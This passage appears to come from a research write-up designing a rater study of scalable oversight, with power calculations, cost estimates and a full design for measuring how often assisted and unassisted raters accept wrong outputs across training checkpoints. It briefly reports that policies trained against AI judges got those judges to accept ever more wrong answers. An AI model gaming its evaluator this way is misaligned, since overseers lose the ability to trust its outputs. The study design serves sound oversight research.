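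The correction also needs human labels at every checkpoint and in both arms. Suppose assisted raters accept 30% of the weakest checkpoint's wrong outputs and 40% of the strongest's, while the AI judge accepts 25% and 28%. A team that collected human labels only at the weakest checkpoint would add 5 points to both of the judge's rates and report a slope of 0.03 instead of 0.10. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns more generally that estimates can be biased when a judge's performance is uneven across the evaluation set.

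Agreement between AI judges and people will probably vary across checkpoints and between arms. In Wang's experiments, AI judges accepted more and more wrong answers as policies trained against them, and people's acceptance may not rise at the same rate. Agreement may also differ between the arms, since debate helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study but not most of the AI judges. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition, or at least 1,200 labels for 20 checkpoints and two arms.

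AI judges can't replace most gold labels either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of gold labels needed.

### A complete design

The following design for the running example combines shared outputs, screening and short assignments. It treats confidence ratings as a secondary measure and uses no AI judges or early stopping.

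| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task | Reading questions, with three minutes per output, including time to read any critique |
| Training runs | 20 from one starting model, each with its own seed |
| Checkpoints | One per run: 10 from runs stopped early (strength 0) and 10 from runs trained to the end (strength 1) |
| Arms | With one fixed critic, and without it |
| Raters | 200, with 100 in each arm |
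| Judgments per cell (one checkpoint in one arm) | 120 of wrong outputs and 120 of correct ones |
| Work per rater | 12 wrong and 12 correct outputs from each end of the scale, 48 in all |
| Sessions | An hour of training, then three sessions of 48 minutes with 16 outputs each |
| Total | 9,600 judgments: 480 hours of judging and 200 of training |

Both arms use the same outputs, and each output gets one verdict per arm. Every session mixes weak and strong checkpoints in a random order. The team tells all raters that half of the outputs are wrong. Otherwise the assisted raters might learn this from the critic's comments, while the others would have to guess.

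The team pairs each early checkpoint with a late one and picks wrong outputs on questions that both got wrong. If the two checkpoints are right 50% and 90% of the time, this takes between 1,200 and 2,400 questions with reliable answers. No rater sees the same question twice.

The primary analysis is the two-stage test of the assisted slope, with a two-sided 5% significance level and 18 degrees of freedom. The logistic model of the assisted arm serves as a check. The power calculation rests on these assumptions:

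| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted false acceptance | 0.40 rising to 0.60 | Rise measured by Wen and colleagues |
| Assisted false acceptance | 0.30 rising to 0.40 | Running example |
| Variance of a single verdict | 0.25 | Largest possible value |
| Scatter of checkpoints in each arm | 0.05 | Wang's AI judges and small policies |
| Correlation of that scatter between arms | 0.8 | Guess |
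| Standard deviation of raters' slopes in each arm | 0.15 | Rough estimate from ten programmers |
| Standard deviation between wrong outputs | 0.20, with the same outputs persuasive in both arms | Guess |
| Errors in gold labels | Equally common at both ends | Requires checking |
| Fatigue and practice | Equal effect on both ends | Random order |

The variance of the assisted slope is the sum of the parts from checkpoints, raters and single verdicts:

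0.05²/5 + 0.15²/100 + 1/2,400 = 0.00050 + 0.00023 + 0.00042 = 0.00114

The standard error is therefore 0.034. Multiplying it by 2.96 gives a minimum detectable slope of 0.10, so the smallest divergence the study can detect with 80% power is a rise of 10 percentage points in assisted false acceptance. For the change in benefit, the minimum is 0.11, and the study has about 73% power to detect the running example's change of 0.10. It would almost certainly detect the unassisted rise of 0.20.

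The most doubtful assumptions are the two spreads, so the next table varies them.

| Checkpoint scatter | Spread of raters' slopes | Minimum detectable assisted slope | Minimum detectable change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A simulation of the full design should confirm these figures before anyone hires raters.

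At the rates Wen and colleagues paid for reading questions, the verdicts cost about $22,000. Paying raters for their training at the same hourly rate adds $9,000. If as many people drop out as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the team has to recruit about 270 raters to end up with 200. Training 20 policies as small as Wang's takes less than a day on one high-end graphics processor, though large ones need far more compute. Without screening, judging would take 1,440 hours instead of 480. If raters judge programs at ten minutes each, the design takes 1,800 hours including rater training, and each rater needs eight one-hour judging sessions instead of three.

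The two spreads also limit how much the remaining methods can help. Five-step confidence ratings would lower the minimum detectable slope from 0.10 to about 0.095 at best, and an AI judge would lower it to about 0.097, because both methods reduce only the noise in single verdicts. Doubling the number of raters would lower the minimum to 0.085 but take another 680 rater hours. Spreading the original judgments over 40 training runs instead of 20 would lower it almost as far, to 0.086, with no extra rater hours.
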